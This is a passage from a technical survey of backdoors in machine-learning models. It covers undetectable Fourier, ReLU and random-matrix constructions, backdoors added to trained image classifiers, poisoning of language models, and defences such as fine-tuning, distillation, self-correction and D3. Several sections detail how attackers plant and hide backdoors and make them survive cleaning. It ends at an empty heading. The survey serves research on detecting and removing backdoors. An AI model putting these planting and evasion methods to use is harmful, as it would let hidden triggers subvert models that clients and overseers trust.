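In practice, training usually starts from random weights and adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their undetectable backdoors survive such training. They say a natural target for further work is a backdoor that is planted in the random starting values and persists under gradient descent.

The formula for the features suggests how further training would affect the backdoor. A gradient step on one training example x adds a multiple of x to g, so g·k changes by the same multiple of x·k. Once g·k has drifted by 0.5, adding k turns the angle by whole circles, which leaves that feature unchanged. There is no drift if the clean inputs have no component along k, but the construction does not guarantee this. How quickly the backdoor fades therefore depends on the data and the learning rate. The construction in the persistence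 theorem could keep the backdoor from fading, but it requires three visible copies of the network side by side.

### A version with ReLU features

The same paper sketches a backdoor for random ReLU networks. Each feature is ReLU(g·x), where x is the input and g is a random vector, and the model approves an input if the average of the features exceeds a threshold τ. Training sets only τ. The malicious trainer draws the vectors g with variance 1 + θ instead of 1 along a secret direction that involves few input entries. Adding λ times this direction to the input spreads out the values of g·x. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, this can only raise the average, so the backdoor produces approvals but not refusals.

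For inputs of length 1, the average is normally about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 3, the trigger raises it to about 1.74. Retraining the threshold does not help, because with a threshold above 1.74 the model would refuse every ordinary applicant.

The secrecy of this backdoor depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting extra variance along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. This problem is hard if, as conjectured, it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph. The guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one because a test's advantage over random guessing shrinks to zero as the network grows but may not shrink faster than one over every polynomial.

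### What the key is worth

Removing a backdoor achieves little if attackers can do the same damage without the key. In an honest version of the ReLU network above, adding a vector of length 3 in almost any direction raises the average to about 1.26, also far above a threshold near 0.40. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make a similar criticism of the Fourier backdoor. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what its owner can do with the best an efficient attacker can do without the key. A strength above one means the key gives an advantage. They report that the Fourier backdoor's strength is below one, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

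The size of the key makes this plausible. For an input with 10,000 entries, a key with 100 non-zero entries has length 20. But a random change of length 0.5 already makes the new feature values almost unrelated to the old ones, so an attacker who tries a few such changes should find one that flips the answer. If so, removing the backdoor would leave the client with a model about as easy to fool as before.

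### Making distant inputs look alike

The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues propose causes the opposite kind of error. Its owner can change an input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. In a security system, this could hide a real difference or create a false match. The construction applies to deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are standard normal values, and training never changes them.
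- The later layers can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs only within fixed limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

Multiplying data by a random matrix is an established way to reduce its number of dimensions, because it roughly preserves distances. The second constraint is more restrictive because it rules out later layers that reduce the number of dimensions. An ordinary ten-class classifier therefore does not qualify.

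The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x. The trainer picks z first, then draws each row of A from the normal distribution, conditioned on the row's product with z being tiny. For example, if z = (1, −1, 1, −1), the ordinary random row (0.9, −0.3, 0.4, −1.2) has a product of 2.8 with z. Subtracting 0.7 × z from the row gives (0.2, 0.4, −0.3, −0.5), whose product with z is zero. With thousands of entries instead of four, the adjustment to each entry is very small.

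This is hard to notice because honest matrices almost always have such lists too, and no known efficient method finds them. The malicious trainer simply knows one. The sampling procedure slightly favours matrices that have many such lists, but the number varies so little that the honest and backdoored distributions nearly coincide. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

largest advantage of any test ≈ √(m/n)

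strength of the backdoor ≈ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. With m = 100, no test has an advantage of more than about 0.1, and the strength is about 10²⁷/β. These figures drop the constants, so they show only the scale. The value of β can also be large. With the common leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, each layer may reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100.

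The bound on tests holds even for a client with unlimited computing time, which makes it stronger than white-box undetectability. It is also weaker, because √(m/n) shrinks slowly. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test, adding up the squares of all the entries, achieves an advantage of this order. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it typically varies by about 1,400 either way.

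### Training above a frozen layer

The client cannot remove this backdoor by training the later layers, no matter how long the training runs. To separate x from x + z, those layers would have to greatly magnify a tiny difference, which the second constraint rules out. Training on triggered examples with correct labels would not help, because the first layer discards the information that distinguishes them from clean examples.

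Ordinary computer arithmetic limits the backdoor. In the example with 10,000 pixels, each entry of Az would be around 10⁻²⁸ in exact arithmetic. Storing A in 32-bit numbers introduces rounding errors that raise this to roughly 10⁻⁶. The owner would still have a large advantage, but far smaller than the formula gives.

The theorem does not cover a client who unfreezes the first layer. A gradient step adds a multiple of the training input x to each row of A, so the corresponding entry of Az changes by that multiple of x·z. If the multiple is 0.0001 and x·z is 50, one step changes an entry by 0.005, which destroys the extreme precision the trainer built in. But the backdoor may still work. The best efficient method Bogdanov and colleagues cite for finding such lists gets the entries of Az down to about √m, or 10 here, again dropping constants. The owner would keep an advantage until the changes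 added up to about that size. It is unknown whether they do in a real training run, or how hard the search would be for outsiders once A is no longer purely random.

In their experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues kept the layer frozen. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing, to turn each image into a list of numbers that reflects its content. A simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate. In the example they show, the network's outputs for an image and its altered version were much closer than its outputs for two images of the same type of clothing. The first layer had m = 256 and n = 784. At that size, with constants dropped, the formula gives a strength below one and an upper limit of about 0.57 on a test's advantage, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not the guarantee.

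In a separate test, Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The length of Az was about 10⁻¹⁰ for the planted key, while the shortest length that any of three search methods found was 0.03. These keys were far stronger than the theorem allows for matrices of that size, so a test with unlimited computing power could probably detect them. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they leave the question open.

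### Pre-trained image classifiers

The obfuscated backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues need no random features, but they require too much computation to be practical. Two papers from May 2026 instead apply the idea of hidden extra variance to modern image classifiers. Both add the variance to trained weights in the last layers, rather than to random starting values in the first.

Choudhary and colleagues start with a finished classifier and leave its image-feature extractor unchanged. They add small multiples of a secret sparse direction to some weights in the final fully connected layers, along with random noise to hide the change. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes the image's features along the secret direction. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA, under stated conditions on the size of the noise and the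 added signal.

Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce the noisy comparison model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because the noise leaves the classifier's answers essentially unchanged and a sound detector must therefore accept the noisy model as clean. In their experiments, the classifier gave the same answer with and without the noise on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. Both points are fair. The proof applies to a client who wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, but it does not protect the attacker from a client who rejects any model with unexplained noise in its weights, or who can compare the model with the original.

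Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on three data sets. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for the small network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for the transformer. The transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy, but ResNet-18 fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, a drop that a client would notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. Three detection methods did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12.

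The same paper reports the results of fine-tuning on 1% of the training data for 20 epochs (passes through the data). On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time against the convolutional network and the transformer. On traffic signs, its success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. The backdoor was weaker but had survived, since the trigger worked on only 2.8% of images in the clean version of that network.

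The undetectability proof does not predict any of these results because it does not cover further training. The gradient partly explains them. A training step changes the weights along the secret direction only to the extent that clean features have a component in that direction. The attack works best when this component is small, which also slows removal of the backdoor. But the component is not zero, and for a layer with 512 inputs and a secret direction with 22 non-zero entries, it would typically be about a fifth as long as the feature vector.

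Here the planted weights are all in the last layers, so a client could remove them by discarding those layers and training new ones on the untouched feature extractor. The trigger might still work to some extent as an ordinary adversarial example. By contrast, retraining the last layer cannot remove the Fourier backdoor, because the hidden layer has already flipped every feature.

### A backdoor along a learned direction

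Eggen and colleagues find the direction, already learned by the network, that best separates two classes, such as two types of blood cell. They amplify it in an extra layer near the output, then merge that layer into the output layer so that the final architecture looks normal. An attacker can then optimise a change to an image to push the image from one class towards the other.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can detect the change, but they have no proof. The proof for random ReLU networks does not apply here because it requires normally distributed weights and a random secret direction. Trained weights follow no known distribution, and a client could estimate a direction that separates two classes. They also restrict the claim to clients who have no clean model for comparison.

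They tested ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with 16 combinations of network and class pair. The defences included pruning (removing weights that matter little on clean data), clipping (limiting the largest weights) and adding random noise to the weights. They stopped each defence before accuracy on clean data fell by more than about five percentage points. The table gives attack success for six of the combinations, and its third column shows how often the same trigger worked on the clean model.

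| Network | Source → target | Clean model | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Basophil → eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 89% |
| ResNet18 | Erythroblast → basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet18 | Lymphocytes → debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Transformer | Basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% | 93% |
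| Transformer | Lymphocyte → monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |
| Transformer | Automobile → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

Eggen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences neutralises the backdoor without making the model unusable. Their results support this for some class pairs, especially basophil to eosinophil. But clipping reduced attack success for erythroblasts to 54%, which is within the margin of error of the clean model's 49%. For automobiles, the trigger worked almost as well in a model without the backdoor, so a high success rate after a defence is weak evidence that the backdoor survived.

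They also report high attack success after five epochs of fine-tuning, and after fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning. They accept that enough fine-tuning would remove the backdoor, since it would eventually amount to retraining the model. They argue that the backdoor resists removal because it lies along a direction the classifier needs, so removing it would damage normal performance. They suggest that the persistence guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues extend approximately to their setting. But those guarantees depend on either a verifier that stays inactive on clean inputs or three copies of the network, and this backdoor uses neither.

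## Proofs that cleaning can work, and what they assume

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Deep networks do not have such losses. Other proofs avoid this condition by changing how the suspect model is used, for example only to label data for a new model, but they need their own assumptions about the data or the attacker.

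### A loss with a single lowest point

A loss L is strongly convex if there is a constant μ > 0 such that, for any two settings u and v of the weights,

(∇L(u) − ∇L(v)) · (u − v) ≥ μ‖u − v‖²

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the settings. The loss then curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. It has exactly one lowest point, and the gradient is zero nowhere else. Gradient descent with suitable steps therefore ends at the same weights wherever it starts.

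In the setting of Li and colleagues, an attacker replaces a share α of the training data with triggered, wrongly labelled examples. The client then fine-tunes on clean data from the original distribution. The lowest point of the clean loss is the model that honest training would have produced, so a client who reaches it has undone everything the poisoned data did. The theorem says that stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to one over the step number, comes within a distance ε of that point after

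αγ / (ε(αμₚ + (1 − α)μ_c)) steps

Here μ_c and μₚ are the curvature constants of the clean and poisoned losses, and γ limits how fast the gradient of the poisoned loss can change. With α = 0.1, μ_c = μₚ = 1, γ = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 steps, and doubling the poisoned share doubles the bound.

The exact formula is doubtful. The standard result behind it bounds the squared distance, which would make the number of steps grow with 1/ε². The formula also leaves out the distance between the two losses' lowest points. But the conclusion that the backdoor eventually disappears is sound. It also holds against a stronger attacker than the paper considers, because the lowest point is the same even if a malicious trainer wrote the starting weights by hand.

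### Flat directions

A model with one weight a and the loss ½(a − 1)² illustrates the theorem. The gradient is a − 1. Starting from a = 3 with a learning rate of 0.5, the weight goes to 2, 1.5 and 1.25, so its distance from the clean value of 1 halves at each step. After ten steps the distance is about 0.002.

If the model has a second weight b = 5 that, like v in the toy loan model, affects the output only when a trigger is present, cleaning never changes b. The loss is flat in the direction of b, so the bowl becomes a trough with a line of lowest points at a = 1. Two settings that differ only in b have the same gradient, so the left side of the inequality above is zero while the right side is positive, and strong convexity fails.

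A small penalty on b restores it. Adding ½λb² to the loss, with λ = 0.01, multiplies b by 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995 at each step. The half-life of b is then ln 2 / −ln 0.995, or about 138 steps, compared with one step for the error in a. The backdoor in the toy loan model works only while b is at least 0.96, so it fails after 330 steps. If an attacker started b at 500 instead of 5, the backdoor would last only about 919 steps longer.

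Adding a penalty does not make a deep network's loss strongly convex. Swapping two different units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, the loss or the size of the penalty. The loss therefore has at least two lowest points, but a strongly convex loss can have only one. It may also have many flat directions, and in the persistence theorem's three-copy network the gradient is zero in all of them.

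The theorem can apply when a client trains only the last layer, with a suitable loss and a small penalty. But the random Fourier backdoor survives this kind of training, even when fine-tuning reaches the unique minimum.

### Fine-tuning real networks

Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the training data with one of three triggers: a pasted patch, a faint overlaid image or a slight warping. They then repeatedly updated each model on clean images for five epochs at a time, rotating or recolouring the images a little more with each update to imitate data that drifts over time.

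Attack success started at 99% or more and declined with successive updates, while clean accuracy stayed level. Backdoors with more visible triggers lasted longer. Poisoning a larger share of the data also made backdoors last longer up to a point, but beyond that it reduced their duration to zero, which the theorem does not predict.

The learning rate mattered much more than the length of training. Training for 20 epochs per update instead of 5 made little difference. A constant learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.01 removed the backdoors, but after 15 updates clean accuracy had dropped from 99% to 91% on digits and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues avoided this damage by raising the rate gradually to 0.5 and lowering it again to zero within each update. In most cases, one such update reduced attack success to below 50%, and after 15 updates clean accuracy was still 99% on digits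 and 91% on CIFAR-10.

The penalty on weights cannot explain this. Li and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the effect of each gradient by about ten. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight that the clean loss ignores would have a half-life of about 14,000 steps, or 57 updates on CIFAR-10 if they kept the original batch size. Under the rising and falling schedule, one update would shrink it by only about 26%. The gradient on clean data must have been the main cause, by changing weights that the backdoor shared with ordinary classification.

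These attackers could poison data but had no control over training, so they could not steer the backdoor into a flat direction. The client also had plenty of clean data, from the half of the training set that the original model had not used. A success rate just under 50% would count as removal here, although that is far above the false-alarm level.

Incomplete cleaning can make a backdoor harder to find. Neural Cleanse, a detection method that reconstructs possible triggers, gives each model a suspicion score and flags any model that scores above 2. On CIFAR-10, one ordinary update lowered the average score for the patch backdoor from 3.13 to 1.00, and the scores for the other two backdoors also fell below 2.

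### Training a new network on the model's answers

Flat directions protect a backdoor only while the client keeps the delivered weights. In distillation, the client instead trains a new network, the student, on the suspect model's outputs for clean inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not state a result about distillation, but one follows for their signature backdoor, which changes the model's outputs only on validly signed inputs.

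If the client distils both the backdoored model and the honest one, using the same inputs, starting weights and random numbers, the two students will almost certainly end up with identical weights. The two models disagree only on inputs that carry a valid signature, and the client has practically no chance of finding one. If each input has at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of carrying a valid signature, the chance that a million inputs include one is at most about 3 × 10⁻³³. Without such an input, the models' answers agree and every gradient step is the same. The student of the backdoored model then contains no verifier, and a signed loan application affects it no more than it would affect a student of the honest model.

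The conclusion is weaker for black-box undetectable backdoors in general. No efficient test can tell the two students apart without the backdoor key, but someone with the key might find that the trigger still works. With the Fourier backdoor, for example, even the answers to clean inputs come from the tampered features, so a student might reproduce some of those features' structure.

With distillation, the bank doesn't have to label applications, but it still has to train a model. That takes a large supply of realistic applications and roughly as much computing power as it hired Snoogle to provide. A smaller student would need less computing power but would probably be less accurate. The student also learns to copy everything the honest model does on ordinary inputs, and Snoogle chose the honest model as well. If the honest model refuses everyone from a particular town, the student will too.

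### Asking a different question

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to mitigate backdoors without detecting them, and with fewer resources than training a new model would take. They started from random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s that a hard or suspicious question can sometimes be replaced by several random ones whose answers determine the original answer.

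Their opening example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. With n = 1,000, suppose P gives the wrong answer for 627 + 585, which should be 212. If u = 440, the first two answers are 67 and 145, and their sum is 212, so the user gets the right answer without running P on 627 + 585. All three calls succeed about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, a majority of the results will be wrong only about 1% of the time.

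This works because the errors are scattered at random. If an attacker instead corrupted every sum that begins with 627, only one addition in a thousand, the first call would always fail. To resist an attacker, each question, taken by itself, must look like a random input from the data. The chance that a question gets a corrupted answer is then no higher than the model's overall error rate.

Security is defined by comparison with clean models, without reference to triggers. For each data distribution, the defender fixes an ideal distribution of clean models that does not depend on the model the trainer delivers. A secure mitigator must turn any sufficiently accurate delivered model into one that is accurate and practically indistinguishable from a random draw from this ideal distribution. In the strongest version of the definition, the probability of any outcome differs negligibly between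 the two. The client therefore gets essentially the same result from a malicious trainer as from an honest one, and although the resulting model may still make mistakes, the attacker cannot choose them.

The client can check the delivered model's accuracy on labelled samples. The security guarantee assumes that the true labels have a known kind of structure that the attacker cannot change.

### Labels with enough structure

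The strongest result concerns inputs that are lists of n yes-or-no entries, written as +1 and −1, with every list equally likely. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of its entries. For example, a bank's rule might be to approve a loan if at least two of the entries x₁, x₂ and x₃ are +1. As a formula, this is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is Fourier-heavy if each of its non-zero weights has at least a certain size τ, which is ½ here.

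The mitigator first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the delivered model and lists the products with large weights. A backdoor that changes the answer to one input in a million shifts each weight by at most two millionths, so it cannot add a product to the list or remove one. The mitigator then estimates the weight of each listed product from the bank's own labelled records. The delivered model affects the result only through the list, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list.

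"Sufficiently accurate" here means an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or about 0.17% for the rule above. The method saves the most work over learning from scratch when the labels follow a more complicated rule, such as a decision tree whose depth is about the logarithm of n. But with 1,000 entries and a depth of 10, the proof allows an error rate of only about 3 in 100 million.

When labels are numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues correct one answer at a time instead of producing a whole clean model. They assume that the true labels are close to a linear function and that the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To estimate the label of an input x*, the mitigator picks two random points on a straight line through x*, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers back to x*. If the answers are 5 at a distance of 0.6 along the line from x* and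 6.5 at a distance of 0.9, the estimate at x* is 2, regardless of the delivered model's own answer there. The mitigator repeats this and takes the median. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of dimensions.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the two answers above are off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the result is off by 0.5. In n dimensions, the error can grow by a factor of about n, because most random points lie near the boundary of the region, far from x*. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, half of them lie in the outer 0.7% of the radius. A refined version uses some labelled data to reduce the growth to about n^0.9 and to stop an attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

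The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line. But for a quadratic function of 100 variables, the constants in the proof allow errors to grow by a factor of about four billion. Some growth is unavoidable, because two low-degree polynomials can nearly agree on almost the whole region and still differ clearly at one point.

### No method for every kind of data

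Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show why some assumption about the labels is necessary. If each input's correct label were chosen by a coin toss, the labels of other inputs would give no information about the label of x*. A client who queried the delivered model could do little more than record its outputs in a table, and a similar number of labelled samples would produce an equally useful table. More generally, a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that a mitigator that worked for every distribution would need at least as many resources, up to constant factors, as learning from labelled samples alone.

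These arguments limit how much mitigation can save compared with training a new model, which a client with enough labelled data can always do. They also apply only to methods that query the model without reading its weights. It is not known whether real loan records, photographs or text have suitable structure, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

### Adding noise to the input

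An older proposal needs less structure. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested that the client add random noise to an input many times and average the model's answers. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise in each of the d input entries has standard deviation s, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / s) × ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′. This limits the effect of any small change to the input, whatever the trainer did to the model. Averaging also blurs correct answers. If the true labels change by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over a region, the average error rises by at most 2Ls√d.

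Adding more noise tightens the bound on a trigger's effect but loosens the bound on the model's error. Take an input with 10,000 entries, L = 0.001 and a model with an average error of 0.05. Noise with s = 0.5 could raise the error to 0.15, and the guarantee would keep a trigger's effect below 0.25 only if the trigger were shorter than about 0.03. The Fourier backdoor's key for an input of this size could have length 20. To limit its effect to 0.25, the formula requires s to be about 308. The bound on the added error is then about 62, which is uninformative for outputs between −1 and 1. Estimating one averaged answer by sampling, to within 0.1 and with 99% confidence, also takes about 1,060 evaluations by the paper's bound.

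Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warned that an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and that error-correcting codes can make a signature backdoor tolerate some noise. In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raised a more basic objection: averaging gives the right answer at x* only if the model is correct at most nearby points, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Snoogle could train its model to approve a favoured applicant's application and every similar one, and the averaged model would still approve that applicant. Self-correction avoids this problem because it queries the model at random points, mostly far from x*.

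### Checking inputs as they arrive

A client could also leave the model alone and try to recognise triggered inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a given class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which differs from f at x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
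4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which.

The defender may read the whole function. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing x* could make the two cases look the same.

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than one over the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot win reliably. The winning strategy combines distillation with voting. The defender labels a small random sample with the suspect function, learns from it, and predicts the label of the input being checked. They repeat this with new samples and reject the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. Each sample must be small enough to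 probably contain no corrupted label. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs give the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning.

That strategy takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, there is no fast defence for general circuits of logic gates, because the attacker can hide a single changed answer inside an obfuscated circuit and no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

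Defending a decision tree takes much less computation. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a given leaf at depth 20, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of inputs to leaves that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf in the original tree or the altered one. The defender therefore follows the input through the tree and rejects it if it ends too deep, which takes no longer than classifying it. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other kinds of model, which would examine how the model reaches an answer instead of learning a replacement for it.

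The game doesn't fit the bank's problem exactly, because Snoogle's customers choose their own applications. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the opposite assumption to the game's, that the data come from nature and the attacker chooses the input.

### Backdoors that enter through data or randomness

Learning also limits what an attacker can do by poisoning data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule. A client with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can run the same procedure and learn it too. So an attacker cannot use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

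In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko compared two rules that depended on a secret key. With an easy rule, the attacker's success and the client's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a rule based on a hard lattice problem, neither the attacker nor the client did better than chance.

The theorem is about reconstructing the backdoor's rule, not removing the backdoor, and the client must first obtain labelled triggers. But once the client has the rule, they can use it to block inputs or to find triggered examples for fine-tuning. The argument also helps with distillation, where the student learns only from labels. If a signature check is hard to learn from examples, a student will not learn it even if the training set includes some signed applications.

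Kaneko's theorem does not cover backdoors that a trainer writes into the weights or plants in the random starting values. A remedy for tampered randomness comes from differential privacy, which protects individuals in a database by adding random noise to published statistics. *GPM* (2025) describes an attack that draws this noise from the same "Gaussian pancakes" as the Fourier backdoor. As a defence, it proposes keeping each noise vector's length but replacing its direction with a fresh random one. A client could do the same to every hidden vector in a random Fourier network and then retrain the last layer. Each vector would need its own new direction, because rotating them all together would only rotate the key with them. The client would also need a source of randomness that the attacker does not control.

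## Experiments on image classifiers

The proofs that cleaning works require structure that deep networks lack, and the proofs that it fails apply only when an attacker has added the necessary structure. For ordinary deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments, mostly on small photographs. Researchers typically train a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They plant a known backdoor by adding a trigger to some of those images, then fine-tune the model on a few hundred to a few thousand clean ones. The outcome depends on the trigger, the number of poisoned images and, to a surprising degree, the fine-tuning settings.

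### Plain fine-tuning

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the training images poisoned. They fine-tuned the whole network on 2,500 clean images.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 95.0% | 1.5% | 91.3% | 90.0% |
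| Pattern generated for each image (Input-aware) | 98.3% | 1.7% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Wave-like stripes (SIG) | 98.3% | 2.4% | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 89.7% | 17.1% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Near-invisible change to each image (SSBA) | 97.9% | 74.8% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| Smooth, low-frequency pattern (LF) | 99.3% | 78.4% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 99.9% | 96.1% | 93.5% | 92.8% |

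Fine-tuning almost removed the patch backdoor but hardly weakened the overlay backdoor. The client cannot detect this difference from clean accuracy, which fell by about one percentage point in both cases.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) had more success against the overlay in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned the same kind of network on about 500 clean images, again after 10% poisoning. Attack success fell from 100% to 4.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.1% to 87.6%. Their training probably moved the weights further and damaged ordinary classification along with the backdoor.

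A small change in the learning rate can determine whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a traffic-sign classifier with a patch backdoor for 50 epochs. The attack still succeeded 93.3% of the time after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005, but 3.1% of the time at 0.01. Clean accuracy was 97.3% and 97.2%, respectively, so a client without the trigger could not have told from accuracy which rate had worked.

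The number of poisoned images also affects whether further training removes a backdoor. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. This worked when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training data. At 1%, the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time with the patch and 82.4% with the overlay. Their plots of the network's internal features suggest a reason. After heavy poisoning, triggered images form their own cluster, which further training can easily reassign to the right classes, but after light poisoning they are mixed in with genuine images of the attacker's target class. An attacker may therefore get a more durable backdoor by poisoning less data, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that very heavy poisoning made a backdoor disappear sooner.

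Results conflict on whether retraining only the last layer removes a backdoor. Min and colleagues reduced attack success to below 5% after heavy poisoning, but in Karim and colleagues' experiments the patch backdoor still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Much of the gap is probably due to the learning rate, which was 0.3 to 0.7 for Min and colleagues and 0.01 for Karim and colleagues.

### The path from the delivered weights to the fine-tuned ones

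To find out why fine-tuning fails, Wei and colleagues examined the models that lie on a straight line through the delivered weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀), for t from 0 to 2

The delivered model is at t = 0 and the fine-tuned one at t = 1, and larger values of t continue in the same direction. The plots show the clean loss and the backdoor loss at each point. The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the attacker's answer on triggered images. The experiments covered four backdoors, and fine-tuning used all the clean images available, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

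Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every trigger except the patch. Fine-tuning had improved the model on ordinary images while keeping its weights in the region where the backdoor works. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the backdoor loss rose and attack success dropped sharply, while the clean loss hardly changed. Weights without a working backdoor were only a little further along the same line, but gradient descent did not reach them because moving there would hardly have reduced the clean loss.

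Wei and colleagues offer a short explanation. If the delivered weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, its slope there is zero, and nearby it grows with the square of the distance:

backdoor loss at t ≈ backdoor loss at 0 + c × t²

The number c depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of travel. Suppose c = 0.3 and the loss starts at zero. The model then gives the attacker's answer a probability of e^(−0.3), or 74%, at t = 1, but only e^(−1.2), or 30%, at t = 2. In a flat direction, c is zero and moving further does not lower this probability.

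The plots are not fully consistent with the table above. In the table, fine-tuning on far fewer images almost removed the Input-aware backdoor, which is also one of the four in the plots. Different fine-tuning settings may explain the difference, since extra clean data should not make a backdoor harder to remove.

Wei and colleagues propose distance-driven detoxification (D3), which searches for the weights furthest from the delivered ones that keep the clean loss at or below 0.1. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 90%. D3 measures distance only in the network's linear layers, to limit overfitting. It also keeps the overall size of those weights fixed, because scaling them all up would add distance without changing any answer.

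With the same 2,500 images, D3 cut the overlay's success rate from 99.9% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. It worked equally well on the overlay with 2,500 artificial images from a generative model, so it may help clients who have no clean data. In practice, the limit on clean loss is a penalty with an adjustable strength. When Wei and colleagues raised the strength from 10 to 40, which favours accuracy, the overlay's success rate rose to 23.4%.

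### Learned, hand-set and built-in backdoors

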